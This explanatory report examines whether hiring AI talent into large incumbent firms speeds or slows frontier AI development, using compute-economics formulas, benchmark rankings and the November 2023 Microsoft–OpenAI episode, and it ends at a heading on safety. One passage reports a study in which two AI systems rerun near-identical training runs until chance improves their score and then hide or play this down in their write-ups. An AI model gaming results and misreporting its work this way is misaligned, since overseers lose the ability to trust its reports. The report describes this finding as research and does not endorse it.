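# Whether concentrating AI talent in a large incumbent firm speeds up or slows down frontier AI development

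## What the question asks and how speed can be measured

Frontier AI development means building the most capable artificial intelligence models of a given time. Few organisations do this work, and they compete for the same small group of experienced researchers and engineers. When a large technology company hires many of these people at once, development might speed up because they get more computing power and steadier funding. It might also slow down because some of them leave, priorities change and a competitor disappears. The question became practical in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and later hiring by Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon has supplied evidence.

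### What a frontier lab does and needs

The main product of a frontier lab is a large language model, a program that takes in text and often images and produces text, code or actions on a computer. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the lab runs an enormous amount of text and code through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The lab then trains the resulting base model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Staff test it for ability and for dangerous behaviour before the company offers it to customers. Throughout, researchers run smaller experiments to find out which changes are worth trying at full scale.

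The people who run these experiments keep much of the recipe in their heads, including what failed, so a company may want to hire a team rather than just read its papers. The team also needs computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute limits both the size of the final model and the number of experiments, and every lab has to divide its chips between these uses and serving customers. Labs also need data, including public text, licensed material, and practice problems that they write or buy. All of this costs money, usually well before a model earns any.

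In this report, an incumbent is a large, established technology company whose main income comes from products other than frontier AI, such as advertising, office software or online retail. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are incumbents. An independent lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company founded to build advanced AI and not owned by an incumbent. The distinction is not sharp because incumbents have invested in both of these labs and also sell their models. For example, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services all carry Anthropic's strongest generally available model, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. An incumbent can therefore profit from frontier AI that its own staff did not build.

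An incumbent that wants a company's staff can buy the whole company, recruit people one at a time, or arrange an acquihire, a deal meant mainly to obtain a company's people rather than its products. In one form of acquihire, the license-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company.

### Three kinds of pace

Claims about speed in this debate often conflate firm pace, team pace and field pace. Firm pace is how fast the hiring company advances, team pace is how fast the people who moved advance, and field pace is how fast the frontier advances, whoever leads it.

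An invented example shows how these measures can move in different directions. An incumbent's best model is twelve months behind the frontier. It hires forty researchers from a start-up whose model is three months behind. The researchers spend half a year adapting their methods to unfamiliar chips and software, and a year after the move the incumbent releases a model six months behind the frontier. Firm pace has risen because the incumbent has halved its gap. Team pace has fallen if the forty would otherwise have stayed three months behind. The leading lab, which had been hurrying because the start-up was close, delays its next release by two months, so field pace falls too. With slightly different numbers, field pace could have risen, because the forty might have used the incumbent's chips to overtake everyone.

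The most important part of the example is the phrase "would otherwise have", because every claim about pace compares what happened with a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Suppose a hired team releases a strong model eighteen months after it moves. The move probably saved the work if the team's old company had been about to run out of money, but it may have delayed the work if that company had just secured a large supply of chips. The staff might also have scattered to several rivals or founded a new lab. And the incumbent would have used the salary money and the chips for something else, perhaps for its existing researchers.

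Looking only at progress after a move is also misleading because every lab is improving. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored five points higher on a leading index than the model OpenAI had released in September. A newly hired team that gained five points over the same weeks would only have kept up. Incumbents also hire people whose recent work looks unusually good or whose employer is in trouble, and either group's progress might have changed without a move. The best available remedy is to compare people who moved with similar people who stayed. This is feasible with thousands of inventors but much harder with a handful of frontier labs. There is no comparison group for the pace of the field as a whole, because there is only one field.

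### The opposing claims

Those who expect a speed-up usually begin with compute, arguing that a team inside an incumbent can run more experiments and train larger models. Checking this requires knowing how many chips the team actually used before and after the move, because the firm may promise compute and then use it for something else. They also argue that an independent lab has to keep raising money from investors, and one failed round can end a training programme, whereas an incumbent can fund training from its profits. If so, comparable independent labs should be cancelling or shrinking projects for lack of funds, which seems more likely at a small start-up than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

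Pooling could also cut duplicated work. Two labs that keep their methods secret will both run many of the same failed experiments, which a merged team would run only once. If so, the combined group should get further per unit of compute than the two did apart. But duplication also reduces risk, because two labs that disagree about method are less likely to get stuck in the same dead end. The remaining argument for a speed-up is that a firm with a very large number of users can put a model in front of them quickly, see where it fails and earn the income that pays for the next one. Evidence for this would be faster improvement on the tasks those users bring.

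Of the claims that concentration slows development, the easiest to check is that people leave. Researchers who chose a small lab may dislike a large firm, and rivals will bid for them once they are unsettled. If departures matter, teams that lose their senior people should slow down relative to teams that keep them. Layers of approval are harder to see from outside, although missed release dates and accounts by former staff give some indication. Competition for chips inside the firm directly counters the compute argument. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, said that the staff of Gemini, Google's family of models, had fought desperately with Google's cloud business over compute. SemiAnalysis also put Google's chance of regaining the lead at zero, but a Gemini model then took first place on a leading index, so its diagnosis of the cause deserves some caution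 too.

Product priorities may pull a team towards features for an existing business and away from general ability. Economists describe a related "replacement effect", in which an established firm has less incentive to introduce an innovation that would displace its own profitable products. Signs of these pressures would be a capable model that the firm builds early and holds back, or a research group that it reassigns to product work. Finally, when a lab's staff leave for an incumbent, its competitors lose a rival. This argument concerns only the pace of the field, which could slow even if the firm and the team both speed up. If it is right, the remaining labs should go longer between releases, although the other factors that affect timing rarely stay constant.

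A separate claim is that moving AI researchers into a large incumbent can undermine their safety work. Some labs began with the stated purpose of making advanced AI safe, and gave researchers time, compute and a say in releases to that end. These conditions may not survive the move, either because of an abrupt reorganisation or because of mission drift, the gradual replacement of an organisation's founding purpose by other aims, usually commercial ones. A team could lose its safety work whether the move sped up its development or slowed it down. The evidence also differs from the evidence on speed: how much compute safety researchers get, whether they can delay a release, whether they may publish, and whether they stay.

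### Yardsticks and their weaknesses

One common measure is the number of months by which a company trails the leading model, counted from the date the leader first reached the follower's current score. This measure is intuitive but relative, so if the leader slows down, followers appear to catch up even if they haven't sped up. The leader also keeps changing. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for much more than three months. A team that needs a year or more to produce its first model will therefore be measured against several leaders in that time.

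Rank on an independent index is a simpler measure. The best-known index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under standard conditions. Its Intelligence Index averages nine tests, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It mainly tests models on English text.

Scores are hard to compare over time because the tests change. Models master the old tests, and labs may tune their models to public questions, so the tests have to be replaced. In June 2026, a test of economically valuable tasks carried a fifth of the weight, more than any other (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the October revision dropped it. That revision turned a tie between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models into an eight-point lead for OpenAI's. Both models had 53 points on 9 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*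 (2026). After the revision, again at their maximum settings, they had 57 and 49 respectively in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Any comparison of a company's scores before and after a hiring campaign therefore has to use the same version of the tests.

A model's score also depends on its settings. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its revised index, it reported that Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 35 when it spent little computation on each task and 58 at its maximum, at ten times the cost. No model led on all nine tests at that launch, and six different models led on at least one. Averaged scores are still uncertain. In Epoch AI's index, the plausible range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 158 to 170, is almost the same as that for Claude Fable 5, 158 to 169.

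Public scores also depend on what a company chose to release, as well as on what its researchers achieved. Epoch AI has no results from its own tests for models that companies use only internally. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to an older model on about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Outsiders could not test the related Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

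The most direct measure is the time from hiring to a competitive release. The starting date is unclear because the contract, the arrival of the staff and the arrival of their chips can be months apart. The end date depends on what counts as competitive, and counting releases doesn't settle that. In early September 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that Google had shipped four of its fast, cheaper Flash models in 106 days, while the flagship its chief executive had promised for June was still missing. A release also draws on work that the incumbent's existing staff did before the newcomers arrived. Teams that never produce a competitive model have no time to record, so averaging only the successes makes concentrating talent look faster than it is.

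All of these measures work better for firm pace than for team pace, and the relative ones cannot show field pace. Measuring field pace requires a scale that stays fixed while models improve. Artificial Analysis introduced its separate Progress Index in October 2026 to provide one.

### Who leads in December 2026

In the November scores, two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, rank ahead of Google, the best-placed incumbent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

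The change in Google's rank over the preceding weeks is a reason to be cautious about concluding that independence is faster. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh, behind labs including Meta and two Chinese companies, but eight weeks later Google was first.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September (older tests) | 1st | 2nd | 7th |
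| 27 October | 1st (58) | 2nd (57) | 3rd (50) |
| 30 October | 2nd (58) | 3rd (57) | 1st (59) |
| 18 November | 1st (65) | 2nd (62) | 3rd (61) |

*Place of each lab's best model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with its score where the tests are the same.*

A swing of that size in eight weeks mostly reflects when each company finished and released a model, and much earlier decisions about staff and chips. No theory of how companies organise research can explain it. The order also depends on who sets the tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. On Artificial Analysis's own index of coding agents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58.

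Even a stable ranking would not show whether concentrating talent speeds up or slows down development, because the organisations it compares differ in people, histories and budgets. Answering that question requires knowing how the same people would have fared in the other setting. The November order does not show how Anthropic's staff would have done inside Google, or whether Google's researchers would have been quicker on their own.

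Individual cases give a closer measure, provided one asks the same questions about each. Did a few leaders move, or most of a working team? How much compute did they gain, and did they get to use it? How long did they take to release a competitive model, and how much of that model was their work? Who left afterwards, and how soon? What happened to the organisation they came from? The pace of the field depends heavily on this last question, because the organisation is still a competitor if it refills its posts and keeps training models, but not if it gives up training and builds on other companies' models.

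## What a research team gains from a large firm's computing power

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to know whether it works, by training one model with the change and one without it. A team that is short of chips can test fewer ideas, or has to test them on models too small to show how a large one would behave. But chips are of little use without researchers who have ideas to test on them, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

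These tests take up most of a lab's research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments, generated training data, basic research and models that were never released. The estimate is rough because it rests on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. A team that gains chips by joining an incumbent will probably use most of them for more and larger experiments.

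### A formula for research output

A simple formula for how people and chips combine is

Y = C^a × L^b

where Y is research output per year, C is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers, and the exponents a and b set how strongly output responds to each. The two terms multiply, so output is zero if either input is missing. Exponents below 1 give diminishing returns. With a = 0.5, doubling the chips raises output by 41 percent, and doubling output takes four times the chips, because a team tries its most promising ideas first. Substitution is possible but imperfect: if b = 0.25, a lab that loses half its researchers needs 41 percent more chips to keep its output steady.

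If a and b add up to less than 1, doubling both inputs also yields less than double the output. Many research steps must be done in sequence, and people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

Nobody has measured these exponents well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one way to estimate their relative size. If a lab spends its money efficiently, the ratio of the two exponents should match the ratio of its spending on compute to its spending on people. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make the compute exponent about twice the labour exponent. Tadepalli uses a model with 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, guessed that each researcher would have to become about 3.5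 times as productive for a lab's overall research to double, which is almost exactly what a labour exponent of 0.55 implies. Both sets of numbers are informed guesses, and the choice between them matters a great deal for mergers.

### How far chips can replace researchers

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. For a lab, σ is the percentage by which it raises compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the work. The formula above sets σ at exactly 1.

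Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which means compute can easily replace researchers. When they measured it in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs at the scale of its current models that a lab's research compute could cover, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

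The results disagree because models grew so much over the decade. A fixed amount of computation became far cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment close to the frontier became more expensive because the models it had to resemble needed so much more computation. Meanwhile, wages fell as a share of spending. This looks like labs switching to a cheaper input if the input is measured as raw computation, but like labs paying more and more for something they couldn't do without if it is measured as experiments.

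The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. A later breakdown by Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times what its final training runs used. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not change, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could badly distort the result for experiments. The estimate for raw compute is also fragile, and fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could randomly assign people and compute to teams or, much more cheaply, ask research managers how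 much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

If researchers and large experiments are complements, a team that is short of chips and a firm that has them both gain a lot when the team joins the firm. If they are substitutes, the firm could have made similar progress by giving more chips to its existing researchers.

### A merger worked through

In this illustrative example, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. An incumbent has three times the compute of a smaller lab but the same number of researchers.

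| Arrangement | Compute (C) | Researchers (L) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller lab alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Incumbent alone | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Merged | 4 | 2 | 2.38 |
| Sum of the two, kept separate | 4 | 2 | 2.73 |

*Illustrative research output per year before and after a merger.*

The firm's pace rises by 37 percent, from 1.73 to 2.38. The hired team's pace may rise too, because each of its researchers now has twice as many chips, and average output per researcher in the merged group is 1.19, compared with 1 for the team before it joined. Yet the merged group produces less than the two organisations did separately.

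Adding 1 and 1.73 assumes, however, that the two organisations never discovered the same thing. If a share d of the smaller lab's work repeated the incumbent's, their combined contribution was only 1.73 + (1 − d). This equals the merged firm's 2.38 when d is 2.73 − 2.38, or 0.35. Leaving aside how rivals react, the merger therefore speeds up the field only if more than about 35 percent of the smaller lab's work was duplication.

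Disruption raises the level of duplication needed for the merger to help the field. Suppose the hired team and its chips produce nothing for the first six months, while the incumbent's existing staff carry on as before. The merger then helps the field over two years only if duplication exceeded 52 percent. The threshold is 68 percent over one year and 42 percent over five. The incumbent's own pace still rises by 28 percent over the two years, so it can be right to think that the deal sped it up even if the deal slowed the field.

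With Tadepalli's exponents, which add up to 1, the merged group produces 2.73 and the separate organisations 2.64. The merger helps even without any duplication, because it spreads the chips more evenly over the researchers. But the gain is only 3.5 percent a year, and the group would need almost six years to make up for six lost months. Under these assumptions, a slow or unhappy move can lose more output than pooling the chips adds.

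The formula also leaves out what the two groups teach each other. If the smaller lab has better methods, the incumbent's staff can adopt them immediately. The firm gains a lot from this, but the field gains less because the methods already existed.

Labs don't publish their failed experiments, so it is hard to know how much work they duplicate. Denain and Wu offer indirect evidence. They reasoned that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying a leading model's behaviour or training on its outputs, and should therefore use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Without its Hailuo models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent, close to OpenAI's, although that figure is a lower bound.

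How much two labs' discoveries overlap probably depends on how far one is behind the other. The leading lab already knows most of what a lab a year behind discovers, even if the trailing lab spent little to discover it, so the field loses little when the trailing lab stops working as a separate group. The field loses more when two labs level at the frontier merge, unless they have been running the same experiments.

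### Owning chips and giving them to researchers

The example assigns all four units of compute to research, but an incumbent may not intend to do that. It can rent the same chips to cloud customers or use them to run its own products. Research managers have to compete with these uses for chips, because a cloud contract brings in money soon and an experiment may never bring in any. If one of the merged group's four units goes to customers and products, the group's output falls to 2.06, and the merger helps the field only if at least 67 percent of the smaller lab's work was duplication.

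Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. That estimate is global and doesn't show how any particular incumbent divides its chips, but it does show that chips have many other uses. Microsoft, which owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, also ran products such as its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. SemiAnalysis described the same competition for compute inside Google, where the Gemini staff quarrelled with the cloud business. Managers can also move chips between research projects, as Google did with a project of Noam Shazeer's, a language-model researcher. A hired team is therefore better off with a guaranteed allocation than with a general promise of access to the firm's data centres.

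The leading independent labs have found other ways to get chips. OpenAI owned hardly any in 2024 and rented what it needed. According to Epoch AI, its spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. It has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026. An investor that owns data centres can also supply chips as part of its investment. Anthropic rents some capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, and so does Google, even though it has its own data centres.

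Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows how much compute an independent lab can now plan to buy. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company also plans its own data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the compute commitments in the same filing higher, at roughly $800 billion. Either sum is at least four times the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised, so the plan depends on future income, whereas an incumbent can spend out of profits. A compute supplier that is also a rival can also refuse to renew a contract. Still, a lab that can sign contracts of this size doesn't need to join an incumbent for compute, though the argument for joining is much stronger for a start-up that can't sign them.

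More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet its model led the main index in November 2026. Anthropic had secured more chips by then, however. Such comparisons would be easier if firms published how they divide their compute. Anthropic has started to do this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and similar reports from incumbents would show how much of their compute their researchers get.

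### Whether AI researchers make hired staff less decisive

AI systems now do part of the research at leading labs, which could reduce what an incumbent gains by hiring people. L in the formula then covers AI agents as well as staff. Agents run on chips, so a firm with spare compute could add research labour without recruiting anyone. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In September, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

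In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether such systems could carry out a whole research project. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new way to improve a model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither system had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their write-ups, so a human would have had to check everything.

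Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short of it. So implementing a known idea was also an obstacle, even though these systems are best at writing code. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

Owen and Bye's test covers one technique on a small budget, and both companies have released stronger models since. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)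 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and AI's share drops below half once Tadepalli counts that compute's contribution. On this view, compute limits AI labour as it does human labour, because AI's ideas also need testing on chips.

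These findings are compatible if AI mostly speeds up people who still choose the questions and check the answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI takes over more tasks, the human ones increasingly limit the pace. People who do those tasks well become more valuable, while those who mainly wrote code become less so. An incumbent might then gain more from hiring a few research leaders than from hiring a lab's whole staff, provided it has a strong model for them to work with. If no human tasks remained, progress would depend mainly on chips and the quality of a firm's own AI systems, and hiring another lab's researchers would add little beyond any secrets they knew.

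## Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023

In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. At the time, no company had released a better language model than OpenAI's GPT-4. A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. The board's duty was to OpenAI's founding mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all humanity. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, more than any other investor, but had no seat on the board.

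### The five days

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4, and a few other researchers.

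GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed Microsoft's side of the events from more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The exhibits are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims, but the messages among them have dates and times. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had only a few minutes' warning of Sam Altman's dismissal. By Saturday evening, his lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file it on Monday morning. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, which would have matched their pay and replaced their unvested equity (shares that OpenAI had promised them but not yet handed over). That is about $32 million per employee and almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

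Nadella regarded the subsidiary as a fallback. He was also working with Altman to get the board to reverse its decision, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever later testified that the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI, but that practical obstacles ended the talks. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team.

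OpenAI's employees answered on Monday with an open letter to the board. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and that they would leave imminently unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The letter had 505 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023), and more than 700 by the evening, according to Jones in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023). Sutskever signed it, although he had helped to remove Altman. In 2026, he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had signed to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026).

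On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told OpenAI's staff on X that if they needed a role at Microsoft, there was one "that matches your compensation", according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. Altman was meanwhile negotiating his return to OpenAI, and consulted Nadella and Scott by text message about who should sit on a new board. Late that night OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and the transfer to Microsoft never happened.

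### The case that the work would have continued at full speed

Patel and Nishball (2023) made the most detailed argument that the move to Microsoft would speed up development in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, a SemiAnalysis article published on the Monday, when the move looked settled. Altman and Brockman had considered founding a new company, which Patel and Nishball estimated would have set the work back by more than a year. A start-up would have had to rebuild GPT-4 and would have struggled to find enough chips to train a successor before Anthropic or Google did.

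The team would have avoided most of this inside Microsoft. Microsoft had the legal right to use GPT-4's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Weights let a team run a model and train it further, but they don't show how to make the next one. The team would have wanted OpenAI's training code and data for that. Both were on Microsoft's servers, but Patel and Nishball did not know whether Microsoft could lawfully give the new unit access to them. If it could, the researchers would have started almost exactly where they had stopped. If it could not, Patel and Nishball estimated a delay of only four to six months, because they thought the people mattered far more than the files.

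| Route for the departing staff | GPT-4's weights | Training code and data | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with full access | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Microsoft, with restricted access | Yes | No | 4–6 months |
| New start-up | No | No | More than a year |

*Patel and Nishball's estimates of the time lost under each arrangement.*

Microsoft also had people who knew OpenAI's systems from the inside. Luciano-Adams (2026), reporting from the Musk trial in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, wrote that Microsoft's 2023 agreement let it place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI over three years. Nadella agreed in court that Microsoft employees would then make up one in ten of OpenAI's engineers. During the crisis he said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI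 ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his later explanation that he meant the technology, which would not all vanish if OpenAI collapsed. But he had customers to reassure at the time, and the right to use a model in products does not necessarily include the right to give its training code to a competing team.

Patel and Nishball expected that high pay tied to ambitious results would keep the researchers working hard. Nadella promised the new group its own identity and culture, citing GitHub, LinkedIn and the games studio Mojang as precedents. At Microsoft, Altman would also have had no nonprofit board above him.

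Most of this argument compares Microsoft with a start-up. But if OpenAI had carried on under Altman, as it did from the following week, its staff would have kept their code, data and chips. Compared with that, moving to Microsoft would at best have delayed the team slightly, unless Microsoft provided something that OpenAI couldn't, most obviously more compute.

### How much compute the staff would have gained

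Before Microsoft's offer, OpenAI had already secured by contract much of the compute that a start-up might join an incumbent to get. It made Microsoft's Azure its main cloud service in 2016, and Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Researchers who moved to Microsoft would therefore have kept using the same data centres. In testimony that GeekWire reported in May 2026, Nadella said that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had accepted diverting scarce compute from its own AI teams.

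Moving to Microsoft could still have given the staff some additional computing power. Patel and Nishball wrote that one of OpenAI's next training sites, in Arizona, would have more than 75,000 AI chips by the middle of 2024. They estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 that year for training and for serving customers. Nadella could have given the new unit a larger share of those chips.

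The research formula Y = C^a × L^b gives a rough estimate of how much more compute the team would have needed. If it had produced nothing for five months, the middle of the range for restricted access, while it rebuilt its code and data, it would have had to work 26 percent faster for the next nineteen months to catch up within two years. With a compute exponent of 0.5 and the same number of researchers, that would have required about 60 percent more chips, or 45,000 on top of the 75,000 in Arizona. Those 45,000 chips were about a ninth of Microsoft's planned purchases. The true number would have been higher, because OpenAI had other chips. Microsoft could probably have found them, but only by taking them from products and customers that it was building data centres to serve.

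In the short run the team might have had fewer chips than before, because Microsoft still owed compute to OpenAI, which had to keep ChatGPT running whoever was in charge. Patel and Nishball thought Microsoft could redirect some of OpenAI's planned compute to the new unit, and perhaps recover even more through legal action. They also expected it to order more chips to supply both organisations. Lawsuits and chip orders take time, and if the unit had worked with three-quarters of its former chips while it waited, its output would have been 13 percent lower by the same formula.

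Hiring OpenAI's staff would also not have saved much duplicated research. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core AI development to OpenAI, so it had no comparable programme whose failed experiments the new hires could avoid repeating. Microsoft's contribution would have been chips and money, which OpenAI was already getting.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to join Microsoft apparently didn't want to work there. Business Insider published interviews with current and former employees in early December 2023, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarised them. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee considered Microsoft the biggest and slowest of the large technology companies. Several had left such companies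 to work faster, and said that any colleagues who resigned would more likely have joined other AI start-ups. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* drew on the same interviews and added that some staff had felt pressure to sign the letter.

These were a few anonymous people speaking after Altman had won, when admitting to a bluff could no longer hurt them. But their reluctance fits what they stood to lose, since OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that the sale was almost certain to fall through unless Altman returned, and that she understood one of the investment firms had helped to draft the letter. Employees therefore had a large financial reason to sign, and it is hard to tell how many signed out of loyalty to Altman.

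Pay mattered for speed because people who felt cheated would have had a reason to go elsewhere. Sohail reported that a typical OpenAI equity package was worth $2 million over four years, and that Microsoft's promise to match pay was not legally binding. One employee doubted that Microsoft would replace the lost shares at all. The $25 billion in Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft meant to, but OpenAI's staff did not know this figure when they were weighing the offer. Generous terms would also have caused trouble inside Microsoft, which had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen salaries. Hundreds of its employees were reportedly furious about the promise to match OpenAI's pay.

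Other companies also tried to hire OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and people at Nvidia and Meta advertised openings. Nadella testified that he had made his own offer partly to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

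If three in ten researchers had gone elsewhere, the team's output would have been about 9 percent lower, according to the formula with a labour exponent of 0.25. The actual loss would probably have been larger, because the formula treats researchers as interchangeable. Losing the few people who understood one part of the training process could have delayed everyone else.

As for bureaucracy, McLaughlin and Holmes, in *How Microsoft’s Stumbles Led to Its OpenAI Alliance*, quoted three employees who had worked on turning Microsoft's AI research into products and felt that the effort moved at "more of a crawl". That record is poor, but it concerns products from Microsoft's existing research groups, and Nadella was promising OpenAI's staff a separate organisation. He also had a strong reason to keep that promise, because Altman had just shown that hundreds of people might follow him if he left.

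Whatever happened to the team, its rivals would have gained some time. TheWrap's *Sam Altman to Microsoft*, written on the Monday, predicted a temporary opening for other companies while Altman and Brockman built up their group, and expected customers who relied on GPT-4 to make their products work with other firms' models. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, thought it would take the team "a while to re-train" its models but Microsoft could then build them into its products more easily. The effect on the whole field is less clear. Researchers who scattered to other labs would have taken OpenAI's methods with them, which could have sped those labs up, but a weaker OpenAI would have put less pressure on those labs to hurry.

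### What people concerned with AI safety expected

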